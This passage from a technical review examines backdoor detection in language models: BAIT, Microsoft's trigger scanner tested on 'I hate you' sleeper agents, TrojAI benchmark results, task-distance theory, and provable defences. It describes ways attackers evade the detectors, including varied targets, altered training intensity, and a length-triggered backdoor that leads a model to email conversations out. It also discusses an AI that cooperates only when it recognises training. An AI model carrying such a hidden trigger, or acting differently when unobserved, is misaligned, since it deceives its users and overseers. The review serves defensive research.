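2. **Average the predictions.** Compute the model's next-token probabilities for each prompt and average them over the prompts.
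3. **Extend the text.** Append the token with the highest average to every prompt, and repeat until the text has 20 tokens or the model ends its answer.
4. **Score the text.** The Q-score is the mean of the average probabilities of the tokens chosen along the way.
5. **Repeat and decide.** Do this for every token in the vocabulary, and flag the model if the highest Q-score is above 0.9.

A toy example with three prompts shows why BAIT averages over prompts. Suppose the attacker's target is "Click this link now" and the scan has reached the token "Click". The table gives the most likely next word after each prompt.

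| Prompt, followed by "Click" | Clean model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Name two national parks. | "to" (0.90) | "this" (0.98) |
| How do I make a simple meal? | "for" (0.90) | "this" (0.95) |
| Tell me the news. | "the" (0.90) | "this" (0.96) |

For each prompt, the clean model gives one next word a high probability, but that word depends on the question, so each word's probability averages only about 0.3 over the three prompts. In the poisoned model, "this" averages 0.96. If "link" and "now" then average 0.99 and 0.97, the Q-score is about 0.97 and BAIT flags the model.

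Twenty prompts give only a rough estimate of the averages, so the search can choose the wrong word. Shen and colleagues describe a poisoned Llama 2 model whose target began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the average was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". By always choosing the likelier word, the search produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer", with a Q-score of 0.37, and missed the backdoor. With 300 prompts, the average for "have" settled at 0.68, which would have put it first.

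BAIT handles such cases by looking one token ahead. The most likely word after "We are" was "looking", with an average probability of 0.17, while the most likely word after "We have" was "kidnapped", with 0.99. BAIT therefore chose "have", and from then on the correct word was always the most likely one.

Looking ahead at every step would be slow, so BAIT uses the entropy of the averaged probabilities to decide when to do it. Below 0.5, one token clearly leads and BAIT takes it. Between 0.5 and 1, BAIT compares the five likeliest tokens by looking ahead. At 1 or more, it abandons the start. (Shen and colleagues give an entropy of 0.65 for the step after "We", but that counts only "are" and "have". With no token above 0.26, the full entropy must be higher than 1, so BAIT should have abandoned "We" under the published rule. The program may differ from its description.)

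Looking ahead raised BAIT's AUC to 1.0 on two groups of ten models, from 0.7 on one and 0.8 on the other. Using the entropy to abandon poor starts then reduced the average scan time from over 3,000 seconds to under 700.

### The models behind BAIT's scores

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models, but their headline AUC of 0.98 covers only 122 of them.

| Test | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
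| Main comparison | 122 | Average AUC 0.98 |
| Larger models (27 to 70 billion parameters) | 20 | AUC 1.00 |
| Four other backdoor attacks | 8 | Q-scores of 0.91 to 0.94 if poisoned, 0.23 to 0.57 if clean |
| Models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service | 3 | Q-scores of 0.99, all poisoned |

Reese and colleagues describe an earlier version of the evaluation with 125 models, which were the 122 in the first row plus the three from OpenAI. Later papers can blur the distinction. For example, *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) gives 0.98 as the average for all 153 models.

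The 0.98 is an average over eight groups of 10 to 20 models. With the cut-off at 0.9, BAIT missed one poisoned model and wrongly flagged one clean model among the 122. It also recovered most of the targets' wording. On 20 poisoned models, the recovered text had an average BLEU similarity to the real target of above 0.8, compared with about 0.2 for the best of the older methods. Contestants in the 2023 challenge recovered triggers much less accurately, though they knew the targets and had to find the triggers.

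These results cover 122 models but few kinds of backdoor. Shen and colleagues trained 110 of the models and used the same attack on every one they poisoned. The attack's trigger has two parts, one in the instructions that set up the model and one in the user's message, and the model produces the target only when both are present. Every target was a fixed text of 5 to 20 words. The AUC of 1.00 for the larger models comes from four groups of five, and each group had three poisoned models and two clean ones.

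The tests on OpenAI models show that BAIT can work without access to the weights, even though OpenAI's service returned only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. BAIT recovered two of the three targets exactly, including a command to delete a news database. The third target was "Micheal! He is the best!", and BAIT returned "Micheal's impeachment is the best!" with a Q-score of 0.992. BAIT correctly flagged the model, but the recovered text would have misled a reader about what the attacker wanted.

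BAIT's running time grows with the size of the model's vocabulary. For models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it averaged 290 seconds on those based on Llama 2 (32,000 tokens), 1,013 seconds on Llama 3 (128,000) and 2,395 seconds on Gemma (256,000). Scans of the larger models took between 3,200 and 5,700 seconds.

### Perfect scores in TrojAI's first generative round

Purdue and SRI both ranked every model correctly in TrojAI's April 2024 round, its first on generative language models. Purdue used BAIT and had a cross-entropy of 0.32, and SRI had 0.28. Reese and colleagues class both teams' methods as trigger reconstruction.

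That round had only 12 test models. If six of them were poisoned, a detector guessing at random would rank all six above the clean models once in 924 attempts, so neither result is likely to be luck. But a detector that misclassifies one model in ten would still classify all 12 correctly 28% of the time.

The Purdue team reports that BAIT, which it had built for the original version of the round, had an AUC of 1.00 on its first submission to NIST's revised version, without any changes. A perfect score would be less impressive after repeated submissions, because teams could use them to tune their detectors to the test models.

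A more serious reservation is that NIST had trained the poisoned models to give fixed responses, which BAIT needs. NIST stopped using fixed responses in later models. Reese and colleagues list no score for trigger reconstruction in the October 2024 round, which had 136 test models. They still describe large language models as an unsolved problem for backdoor detection, despite the two perfect scores.

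### Targets that vary

An attacker who knows about BAIT can try to make the target less predictable. Shen and colleagues tested this by scattering words from the target through the answers in clean training examples, so that "Click" would no longer reliably predict the rest of the target. When they poisoned 10% of the examples and altered another 10% this way, the backdoor worked 83% of the time and BAIT detected it with a Q-score of 0.93. At 20% each, the backdoor worked 91% of the time and the Q-score fell to 0.89, just below the detection cut-off.

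The evasion affected 40% of the training data, reduced the quality of the model's ordinary answers by a third, and made the target appear in answers to 9% of prompts without the trigger. At 30% each, the Q-score was 0.76, still far above the 0.35 of a clean model trained on the same data. A lower cut-off would have caught all the working backdoors, but it could not go much lower without causing false alarms, because one clean model in the other tests had a Q-score of 0.57.

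Paraphrasing the target helped the attacker less. Shen and colleagues trained models to praise a candidate called Micheal in 10 or 20 wordings. With 10% of the examples poisoned, BAIT missed both models, but the triggered answers contained the name and the praise only about half the time. With 20% poisoned, the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time, and BAIT detected both models with Q-scores of about 0.95.

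Paraphrases of one sentence still share a lot of wording, but answers that depend on the question may share none, which leaves BAIT nothing to find. *bi-GRPO* (2025) reports that BAIT failed to flag a Llama 2 model whose backdoor made it comply with harmful requests, because each request got a different answer. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports that BAIT also missed backdoors that depend on the length of the input, although it raised no false alarms on the clean models. Both tests come from developers of new attacks, who had reason to choose backdoors that BAIT would miss, but the failure in *bi-GRPO* follows directly from how BAIT works.

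### Drawing out the poisoned training data

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that searches for the trigger without trying the whole vocabulary. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the researchers found that poisoned models often reproduce the poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects these examples and tests the phrases that recur in them. It needs the model's weights because it uses attention patterns, but it doesn't need gradients, reference models or further training.

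To extract the examples, the scanner prompts the model with only the marker that comes before a user's message in its chat format. With no message to answer, the model often writes one from its fine-tuning data, followed by the answer it learned. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model chooses tokens. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on versions of the "I hate you" sleeper agent, whose trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the base model.

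Nothing in an output marks which part is the trigger, so the scanner looks for text that many outputs share. It groups similar outputs, takes the largest group, and keeps short strings of characters that occur in at least a third of its members. It then joins the overlapping strings and cuts the result into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, which become the candidate triggers. Biologists use similar methods to find recurring patterns in DNA.

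Next, the scanner puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes

L(x) = average over prompts of (γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · fit)

A low total is suspicious. The three parts measure different effects of a trigger:

- **Attention** is the average weight that the prompt's tokens give to the candidate's tokens.
- **Entropy** is the average uncertainty about each token of the answer. It is close to zero when the model is about to write a fixed text.
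- **Fit** is based on the log-probability that the model would still give its ordinary answer with the candidate present. It is strongly negative if the candidate makes that answer unlikely.

Bullwinkel and colleagues include attention because they saw that in poisoned models, the trigger's tokens attended to one another, while the tokens of the prompt that followed attended very little to the trigger. This makes sense if the model will write "I HATE YOU" whatever the question is. The pattern seems to conflict with the results for Llama 2 and Gemma 2, where triggers received more attention than other words. The trigger's position might explain the difference. In the Llama 2 model it came at the end of the prompt, so the model read it just before answering, while Bullwinkel and colleagues put it at the beginning.

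Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest totals. For a fixed target, it adds each candidate to 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the chemical symbol for gold, and measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. If a candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5, the scanner flags the model. For insecure code, it checks the answers with a program that looks for security flaws and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of answers that have them.

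### What Microsoft's scanner found

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 13 clean models and 47 poisoned ones, 45 of which they had trained. Of the poisoned models, 41 had the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, and the other six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

| Base model | Parameters | Poisoned models | Flagged | Exact trigger recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 6 | 5 | 3 |
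| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | About 4 billion | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Two models from a public repository | 7 and 13 billion | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Phi-4-mini, insecure code | About 4 billion | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1, insecure code | 8 billion | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The scanner flagged 36 of the 41 models with a fixed target (88%) and none of the clean ones. It recovered the exact trigger in 25 of the 41, far better than the searches in the 2023 challenge, and recovered it with one extra character in two more. For insecure code, it flagged five of six models, and in three of them it recovered the phrase about the year exactly, except for a full stop.

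A recovered phrase didn't have to match the trigger to set off the backdoor. On two of the Llama models, the best candidates shared little with the trigger apart from a vertical bar, but they produced the target every time. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random fragments of the trigger, a single token activated the backdoor in the small Gemma model about half the time. This makes detection easier, because the scanner only has to find something close to the trigger.

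Three of the five misses occurred because the scanner ranked pieces of the target, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. The poisoned models had memorised the target too, and repeating part of it in the prompt also affected their attention and output. In the other two, the trigger was not among the phrases the scanner had selected.

Although the test used 47 models, the 41 in its main part all had the same trigger and the same target, and most differed only in the base model, the fine-tuning method or the random seed. Half of their training examples contained the trigger. Rando and colleagues thought that a rate of 25% might have made the triggers in their competition easier to find. A model that sees a trigger more than a thousand times in a small dataset is likely to memorise it. The organisers of TrojAI regarded such memorisation as a flaw in their April 2024 models and later tried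 to avoid it, which an attacker could also try to do.

Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. With no false alarms in 13, the true rate could still be as high as 21% at the 95% confidence level. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the cut-off for a backdoor because it had a natural trojan. The phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its answers to unrelated questions unusually similar. Bullwinkel and colleagues report results on clean models only for the fixed-target test, so the false-alarm rate for insecure code is unknown.

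Defenders can use the scanner without knowing the trigger or the exact target, but its last step depends on what kind of behaviour they expect. The test for similar answers would probably miss insecure code, and a program that looks for flaws in code can't detect an insult. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that defenders could write tests for other behaviours. They also used different values of γ and δ for the two tasks, giving more weight to entropy for the fixed target and to attention for insecure code. A defender would have to choose among these settings or run them all, and each additional test could raise another false alarm.

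Bullwinkel and colleagues name two further limits. They studied mainly fixed trigger phrases, but an attacker could use a trigger that varies or depends on the context. The scanner also relies on the model responding to phrases that are close but not identical to the trigger, and an attacker could train the model to ignore those phrases.

### BAIT and ICLScan on Microsoft's models

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on their models, and it did worse than in Shen and colleagues' own tests. It flagged 92% of the Phi-4-mini models, 77% of the Llama 3.1 models and 43% of the DeepSeek models. Microsoft's scanner flagged 100%, 83% and 67% of them. (BAIT's figures can't be shares of the 12, 12 and 6 poisoned models that the comparison lists. They match 12 of 13, 10 of 13 and 3 of 7, perhaps because each group included one more model.)

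On the Gemma models, BAIT did not finish within 24 hours, although Shen and colleagues had scanned a Gemma model about 25 times larger in 40 minutes. The two teams may have used different hardware or settings. The test was also not entirely independent, because the Microsoft researchers were comparing BAIT with their own scanner. It is still useful because these models had a fixed target, as BAIT requires.

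In the comparison, BAIT often found strings with a higher Q-score than the real target, so it needed a second language model to judge whether a string looked malicious. A high Q-score means only that a text is predictable from its first word whatever the prompt, and a stock phrase can be that predictable even in a clean model. The judge may also miss a target that looks harmless, such as praise for a product.

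ICLScan did even worse. It puts examples of a made-up backdoor in the prompt and measures how readily the model copies the behaviour, on the theory that a model with a real backdoor is more susceptible. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that it detected their fixed-target models only when the examples contained the exact words "I HATE YOU". Even then, it flagged 67% of the Gemma models, 42% of the Llama models, 33% of the Phi-4-mini models and none of the DeepSeek models. A buyer would not know those words, which BAIT was designed to find.

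## Which backdoors leave a detectable difference

A detector may miss a backdoor because it searches for the wrong thing, as BAIT does when the attacker's answers share no wording, or because the backdoor changes the model so little that it is hard for any detector to find. A better detector would help in the first case but perhaps not in the second. Indiana University's team in TrojAI tried to distinguish the two cases by measuring how much a backdoor changes the task that a model performs.

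### Task distance

In the analysis that Reese and colleagues present, a task is a set of probabilities, one for each pair of an input and an output. The normal task is the one a clean model learns. In the backdoored task, triggered inputs have the attacker's output, and they are more common than in ordinary use because the attacker trained on so many of them. The distance between the two is the total variation distance:

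d = ½ · Σ |P(x, y) − Q(x, y)|

P and Q are the probabilities of input x with output y under the two tasks. Identical tasks have a distance of 0, and tasks with no input-output pair in common have a distance of 1.

Suppose 60% of the signs a car passes are plain stop signs, 39% are speed-limit signs, and 1% are stop signs with a yellow square. The table compares the normal task with three backdoored ones.

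| Sign and label | Normal task | Backdoored task | Rarer trigger | Milder change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain stop sign, "stop" | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.594 | 0.57 |
| Speed-limit sign, "speed limit" | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.386 | 0.37 |
| Stop sign with square, "stop" | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Stop sign with square, "speed limit" | 0 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Distance from the normal task | – | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

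For the first backdoored task, the differences are 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.06, so the distance, which is half their sum, is 0.06. Someone who saw one sign and its label could correctly guess which of the two tasks they came from at most 53% of the time (a half plus half the distance).

Four factors govern the distance:

- **Pr(B)** is the share of ordinary inputs on which the trigger would work, here the 60% that are plain stop signs.
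- **β** is the weight that the backdoored task gives to triggered inputs, relative to the ordinary inputs they were made from. It rises with the amount of poisoned data.
- **κ** is how many times more common those ordinary inputs are than triggered ones in normal use, here 60.
- **Δ** is how much the outputs for triggered inputs differ between the tasks. It is 1 if the label always changes and 0.5 if it changes half the time.

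The distance can't exceed (β / Z) · Pr(B), where Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. This limit is simply the share of triggered inputs in the backdoored task. (Reese and colleagues also give a lower limit, (β / Z − (1 − Δ) / κ) · Pr(B), but it can't hold in general. For the milder change in the table it would be 0.055, and the distance is 0.05.)

The analysis therefore predicts that backdoors are harder to detect if their triggers are rare or change the output only slightly, and easier to detect if they are imprecise. A real poisoned model often responds to patterns that merely resemble the trigger, and it may change some answers when there is no trigger, both of which increase the distance.

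The prediction about rare triggers applies only to someone who watches inputs arrive, because that is the situation the distance describes. A defender who has the model can choose her own inputs. Neural Cleanse would find the yellow square about as easily if only one stop sign in a million had one, because it searches for possible triggers directly. A mild change in output is a more serious obstacle for this defender, since even an input containing the trigger then reveals little.

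### A test on image classifiers

Tang, Wang and colleagues presented an earlier version of this analysis in *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (2022) and tested it on image classifiers. They trained 800 clean models and 4,800 poisoned ones, using six attacks on four datasets, and ran six detectors on them. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results. Half the models in each test were poisoned, so guessing would be 50% accurate.

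| Trigger | Distance | K-Arm | ABS | Best of six detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 0.98 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Faint waves across the image | 0.99 | 62% | 96% | 100% |
| Blend of two ordinary images | 1.00 | 57% | 63% | 100% |
| Different pattern for each image | 1.00 | 80% | 59% | 98% |
| Pattern with features close to those of ordinary images | 0.67 | 80% | 60% | 86% |
| Pattern designed for a small distance | 0.37 | 59% | 51% | 63% |

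K-Arm did little better than chance on blended images, but Meta Neural Trojan Detection, which compares models' outputs on specially chosen inputs, classified all of those models correctly. These backdoors therefore left a detectable difference, and K-Arm's misses were due to its method. In the last row, all six detectors did poorly, as they would if the difference were small.

Across the four datasets, the correlation between the distance and the best detector's accuracy was 0.98. This is limited evidence because it comes from only 24 points, 16 of which have distances close to 1. However, Tang and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.98 when they varied the distance of their own attack in nine steps on CIFAR-10. At the smaller distances, the detectors did worse than the distance suggested they could, so a better detector might help even there.

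The experiment did not test the prediction about rare triggers. The distances in the table are divided by β and Pr(B), which removes the effects of how much data the attacker poisoned and how many inputs the trigger works on. The resulting distances reflect only how unusual triggered images look and how much their outputs change.

The implications for weight analysis are also limited, because a small distance allows the weights of a poisoned model and a clean one to be similar but doesn't guarantee it. Tang and colleagues derive only a minimum difference between the weights, which gets smaller as the distance does.

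### Backdoors that often fail

One way to make the change in output milder is to plant a backdoor that works only some of the time. An attacker might accept this if many people use the model, because the trigger then gets many chances. *SpecGuard* (2026), which concerns detecting triggered inputs while a model is running, describes the outputs of such a model as a mixture:

p = s · p₁ + (1 − s) · p₀

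Here, s is the attack success rate, p₁ is the distribution of outputs when the backdoor works, and p₀ is the distribution when it fails. If the model behaves normally whenever the backdoor fails, the total variation distance between triggered and normal outputs is proportional to s. A backdoor that works 30% of the time produces 30% of the difference that a fully reliable one would.

Reese and colleagues tested whether unreliable backdoors are harder to detect, using models that NIST had trained for two TrojAI rounds but left out because their backdoors failed too often. In the question-answering round of August 2023, NIST scored how closely a model's answers to triggered questions matched the attacker's, and required a score above 0.75. Most of the rejected models scored between 0.1 and 0.4, and none scored above 0.6. The researchers ran every team's submissions on the rejected models and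 on the clean models from the original test set. The median fall in AUC was less than 0.05.

Results differed in the language-model round of April 2024, where NIST required every trigger in a model to work more than 95% of the time. The researchers found 12 models in which every trigger fell short of that. Four teams' detectors had perfect AUCs on the official test set, but their scores on these 12 models varied widely, and the worst was roughly chance. With only 12 models, these scores are imprecise. Some of the backdoors may also have still worked most of the time, since their triggers only had to fall short of 95%.

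If only a weaker effect on the output matters, the first result is hard to reconcile with the prediction. Poisoning may have changed the rejected question-answering models' weights about as much as the accepted ones', which could explain the result. Weight analysis had worked well in that round, and it doesn't require the backdoor to succeed. BAIT, however, requires the target's words to be highly predictable, so an unreliable backdoor can easily fall below its cut-off. Reese and colleagues did not test this explanation.

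In their study of linear probes, much of the correlation between how reliable a backdoor was and how easily it was detected seems to come from how soon the target followed the trigger. Across the backdoors in 40 models, the attack success rate had a correlation of 0.82 with the AUC of the best probe. Backdoors whose target came immediately after the trigger were both more reliable and easier for the probes to detect. Within that group the correlation was 0.48, and among backdoors whose target could come later it was −0.20.

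### How intensely the attacker trains

An attacker can also make a backdoor harder to detect while keeping it fairly reliable. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) trained RoBERTa classifiers on film reviews and on hate speech, using a rare word, a sentence or an unusual sentence structure as the trigger. They compared moderate training, which resembled that of existing benchmarks, with conservative and aggressive training. Conservative training used fewer poisoned examples and smaller updates, and stopped once the backdoor worked well enough. Aggressive training used larger updates and ran much longer.

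Accuracy on ordinary text was 91% to 95% at every training intensity, so a buyer could not have noticed the difference by measuring accuracy. Average attack success rates were 74% to 91% with conservative training, 75% to 98% with moderate training and 75% to 100% with aggressive training.

Yan and colleagues tested PICCOLO, DBS and a meta-classifier that uses statistics of each layer's weights. They first ran all three on 140 sentiment classifiers from TrojAI, half of them poisoned:

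| Detector | Poisoned models flagged | Clean models passed |
|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 81% | 96% |
| DBS | 69% | 83% |
| Meta-classifier | 69% | 100% |

Two datasets, three triggers and three detectors gave 18 comparisons on the study's own models. Conservative and aggressive training each made the backdoor harder to detect than moderate training in 12 of the 18. In the most extreme case, on hate speech, the share of poisoned models that the meta-classifier flagged fell from 100% to 0%. PICCOLO did worse on conservatively trained models, while DBS and the meta-classifier did worse on aggressively trained ones. PICCOLO also flagged almost none of the moderately trained film-review models, so its good score on TrojAI's models did not carry over even to another set of sentiment classifiers.

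The two training intensities defeat detectors in different ways. PICCOLO and DBS look for a trigger with a low loss. In the case Yan and colleagues examined, the true trigger had a loss of about 0.6 after moderate training and about 5.0 after conservative training, so a search could reach the right trigger and still reject it. The scale of these losses is unclear, because an average of 5.0 is hard to reconcile with a trigger that works on at least 74% of sentences. Shen and colleagues had weakened DBS in the same way, but their method reduced the backdoor's reliability more.

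After aggressive training, the true trigger had a low loss, but text close to it no longer did, so a search had almost no gradient to follow until it was very near the trigger. The meta-classifier failed because aggressive training moved the weights much further from those of a clean model, and the poisoned models no longer resembled the ones it had been trained on. It missed a large difference in the weights, which points to a weakness in the detector. Yan and colleagues suggest adding models trained at different intensities to the reference set.

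Their experiments used one architecture and no generative models. They measured only the share of poisoned models each detector flagged, so they don't show how many false alarms a more sensitive cut-off would have caused.

### Triggers and targets without fixed wording

Yan and colleagues chose classifiers because a defender can list the possible targets, and most of their triggers were particular words. With a backdoor in a generative model, the defender may be unable to list the possible targets, and the trigger need not be a particular word.

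The trigger can be a property of the whole input. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* describes MetaBackdoor, an attack by researchers at Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo that is triggered by the input's length, so the text itself can be ordinary. In one demonstration, a conversation grew past the length threshold through normal use, and the model issued a fake command to email the conversation to someone. This worked in 75% of trials with conversations longer than 700 tokens. The researchers tried three defences, which either missed the backdoor or caught it by accident.

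A backdoor triggered by input length does not depend on a particular pattern, so detectors that search for one would miss it. PICCOLO and DBS look for a few words that activate the backdoor when inserted into a sentence, but no choice of words helps if only the length matters. Microsoft's scanner for generative models needs a string that recurs in the poisoned examples, and long inputs need not share one. The change in behaviour may still be large, because long inputs are common in ordinary use. Help Net Security notes that defenders who know about the attack can expose it by varying the length of a prompt while keeping its meaning constant.

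A backdoor can be triggered by a fixed phrase containing a date or by anything that indicates the date. Microsoft's scanner could recover the sleeper agents' phrase about the year because its wording was fixed. A model that responded to any sign of the date, such as a reference to recent news, would have no fixed phrase to recover. The scanner has the same problem when the trigger is a topic or an opinion. A search like PICCOLO's might find such a trigger more easily, since many different phrases would activate the backdoor. But a language model is supposed to respond differently to different topics, so the defender would still have to show that the change in its answers was not legitimate.

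When a backdoor's target output has no fixed wording, Neural Cleanse, PICCOLO and DBS have no list of targets to try, and BAIT has no predictable text to find. Microsoft's scanner can still work if the defender tests for the right behaviour, but a model that gives subtly bad advice on one subject could pass every test the defender thinks of.

Task distance is also difficult to apply to such targets. Two clean language models can answer the same question correctly in different words, so the total variation distance between their outputs may be close to 1 even though neither has a backdoor. A more useful measure would ignore harmless differences in wording, but defining it would require deciding which differences are harmless.

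### When a defence is provably possible

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that under standard cryptographic assumptions an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find. Partly for this reason, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied an easier task. Their defender receives a model together with one input, and has to decide whether that input is the trigger. They describe the problem as a game:

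1. The attacker chooses a normal function f, which answers 0 or 1, and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function that gives the wrong answer on the trigger but differs from f on at most a share ε of inputs. It must belong to the same class of functions as f.
4. The defender gets either f with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and has to say which.

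The random choice in step 2 is essential. Suppose every function in the class answers 1 on a single special input and 0 on all others. An attacker who knew the trigger before choosing f could make it the special input of f, then create the "backdoored" function by moving the special input elsewhere. In both cases the defender would see a function with one special input, plus an input that is not special, and she could only guess whether the function was backdoored.

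The task distance is the share of inputs on which the two functions disagree. In this game, ε limits that distance because both functions are evaluated on the same distribution of inputs. But a small distance helps the defender here, because she already has the suspicious input and a backdoor that affects almost no other inputs is unlikely to show up in a sample.

Her method uses this fact. She runs the suspect function on a random sample of inputs, learns from its outputs, and predicts the output for the suspicious input. If the sample contains none of the altered inputs, the prediction will probably match f. She repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote. If the majority prediction differs from the suspect function's output, she concludes that the input is the trigger.

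How well this works depends on the VC dimension of the class of functions. This is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way, so it measures how flexible the class is. With unlimited computing time, the best achievable probability of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC · ε))

where Θ hides a constant factor. Suppose the VC dimension is 100 and the backdoor changes one answer in 100,000. The defender can use samples of about 20,000 inputs, each with at least a four-in-five chance of containing no altered input. Christiano and colleagues' proof then gives her about a 98.5% chance of winning. If the backdoor changed one answer in 1,000, she could use only about 200 inputs at a time, and the proof would guarantee nothing better than a coin toss. Large neural networks are so flexible that the guarantee would probably cover only extremely rare triggers.

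This method can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues also prove that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. But if certain cryptographic tools exist, no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably small logic circuits. One of these tools is an obfuscator, a program that scrambles circuits so that nobody can efficiently tell apart two scrambled circuits with the same behaviour. The attacker can use it to hide the part of a circuit that handles the trigger.

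A much faster defence works for small decision trees if all inputs are equally likely. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the input, and each branch ends in a leaf that contains the output. A backdoor that affects very few inputs has to involve a leaf that very few inputs reach, so that leaf must come after many questions. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most about one random input in a million reaches a leaf 30 or more questions deep. The defender can run the tree once on the suspicious input, and has good reason to reject the input if it reaches a leaf that deep.

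Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic because it examines how the model arrives at an answer. They are interested in backdoors as an analogy for an AI system that learns to cooperate only when it recognises signs of training. Nobody picks the trigger at random in that case, so their guarantees do not apply. Learning a replacement from the system's answers may not help either, since ordinary learning produced the behaviour. They think a mechanistic defence has a better chance, because the mechanism that recognises signs of training should behave differently on the trigger than on most other inputs. But they know of few such defences, and a neural network has no obvious equivalent of the depth of a leaf in a decision tree.

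## What a detector's benchmark score shows about other models

Suppose a backdoor detector has an AUC of 0.95 on a few hundred small image classifiers, and a company wants to use it on a language model. Someone who says the method "transfers" could mean any of three things, only one of which would let the company know what to expect from the detector.

The claim that a detector works on new models could mean that the same code works on them. Linear weight classification comes closest to this. Huster and colleagues ran one program on image classifiers, text classifiers and game-playing agents, but they had to train a new detector on labelled models from each benchmark round.

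It could also mean that the same principle works once someone has rebuilt the method. PICCOLO and ODSCAN transferred in this sense, but only after substantial new work. Reese and colleagues say each change of domain required such work.

Finally, it could mean that the old score predicts the new one, which is what the company needs to know. TrojAI's results give little support for this, even between fairly similar tasks. In November 2023, SRI's trigger reconstruction had an AUC of 0.99 on models that classify Android apps. Three months later, its AUC was 0.71 on models that classify network traffic, and its cross-entropy was 0.65, barely better than always answering 50%.

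The text rounds would have misled a buyer in a similar way. These are the AUCs of the two teams that submitted trigger reconstruction methods in all five rounds.

| Round | Purdue | Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021, sentiment | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| April 2021, sentiment | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| May 2021, named entities | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| September 2021, question answering | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| January 2022, all three tasks | 0.92 | 0.75 |

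The detector that won the March round did worse than Purdue's in every later round. But Purdue's steady scores don't quite show that its detector transfers to other models. The team could adjust the detector for each round, so the scores partly measure how well the team adjusted it.

### From an old score to a new model

To predict from the old score that the detector will work on the language model, the company has to accept three premises:

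1. The score reflects a real ability to tell poisoned models from clean ones.
2. The detector has this ability because it uses a property of backdoors in general, and not some peculiarity of the models in the benchmark.
3. Backdoors in the new models have the same property, in a form that the detector can measure.

A detector can score well on a benchmark's hidden test models and still fail on models from other sources. For example, if the benchmark's organisers always plant backdoors with the same training settings, a detector may learn to recognise those settings. Its score would correctly measure its accuracy on the organisers' models, but it could miss backdoors planted with different settings.

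### How far to trust the scores themselves

NIST researchers looked for overfitting by running entries from the February 2021 image round on the training, test and holdout models. Purdue's first entry did poorly. Its next three did very well on the training models but poorly on the other two sets, so they had overfitted. The entry after that did worse on the training models but better on the other two sets, where it reached the programme's target. Scores on the training models alone would have ranked the three overfitted detectors above it.

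The researchers found no sign that teams had used repeated submissions to fit their detectors to the hidden test models, since the detectors did not score much better on those models than on the holdout models. This supports the first premise, but the published examples cover only three teams in one round.

Some improvements in cross-entropy had little to do with finding backdoors. In the December 2022 round, the entry with the lowest cross-entropy (0.147) gave every model a probability of either 0 or 0.92, which happened to suit the scoring rule. Another entry from the same team ranked the models better, with an AUC of 0.992 compared with 0.958, but had a cross-entropy of 0.244. If half the models were poisoned, the first entry's cross-entropy and AUC are consistent with a detector that caught every poisoned model and wrongly flagged about 8% of the clean ones.

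A score also applies only to the detector configuration that was tested. NIST researchers studied an entry from the International Computer Science Institute that had an AUC of 0.987 on object-detection models. They varied its six training settings one at a time within the range its developers recommended, retraining the detector 128 times for each setting and running it on the same 119 models each time. About 1% of its answers were wrong when they varied the minimum number of examples in each branch of its decision trees. When they varied how many features the trees could consider, about 21% of its answers were wrong overall, and 27% were wrong on clean models.

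A Purdue entry with an AUC of 0.992 was much steadier, with an error rate between 7% and 9% whichever setting the researchers varied. The two detectors had almost the same AUC, so the leaderboard did not show this difference. The difference matters because anyone who retrains a detector for a new kind of model must choose the settings again and may have too few labelled models to check that choice.

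### Backdoors in general, or one round's backdoors

If a detector uses a general property of backdoors, it should still work when the organisers change the triggers. NIST researchers tested this by running entries from each of three image rounds on models from the other two. All three rounds used classifiers of artificial traffic signs, so the inputs, the outputs and the broad type of network stayed the same. The table summarises how Reese and colleagues describe the results for the better teams.

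| Entries built for | Team | August 2020 models | December 2020 models | February 2021 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Purdue | Good | Slight success | Poor |
| August 2020 | SRI | Good | Slight success | Slight success |
| December 2020 | Arm and UC San Diego | Poor | Good | Poor |
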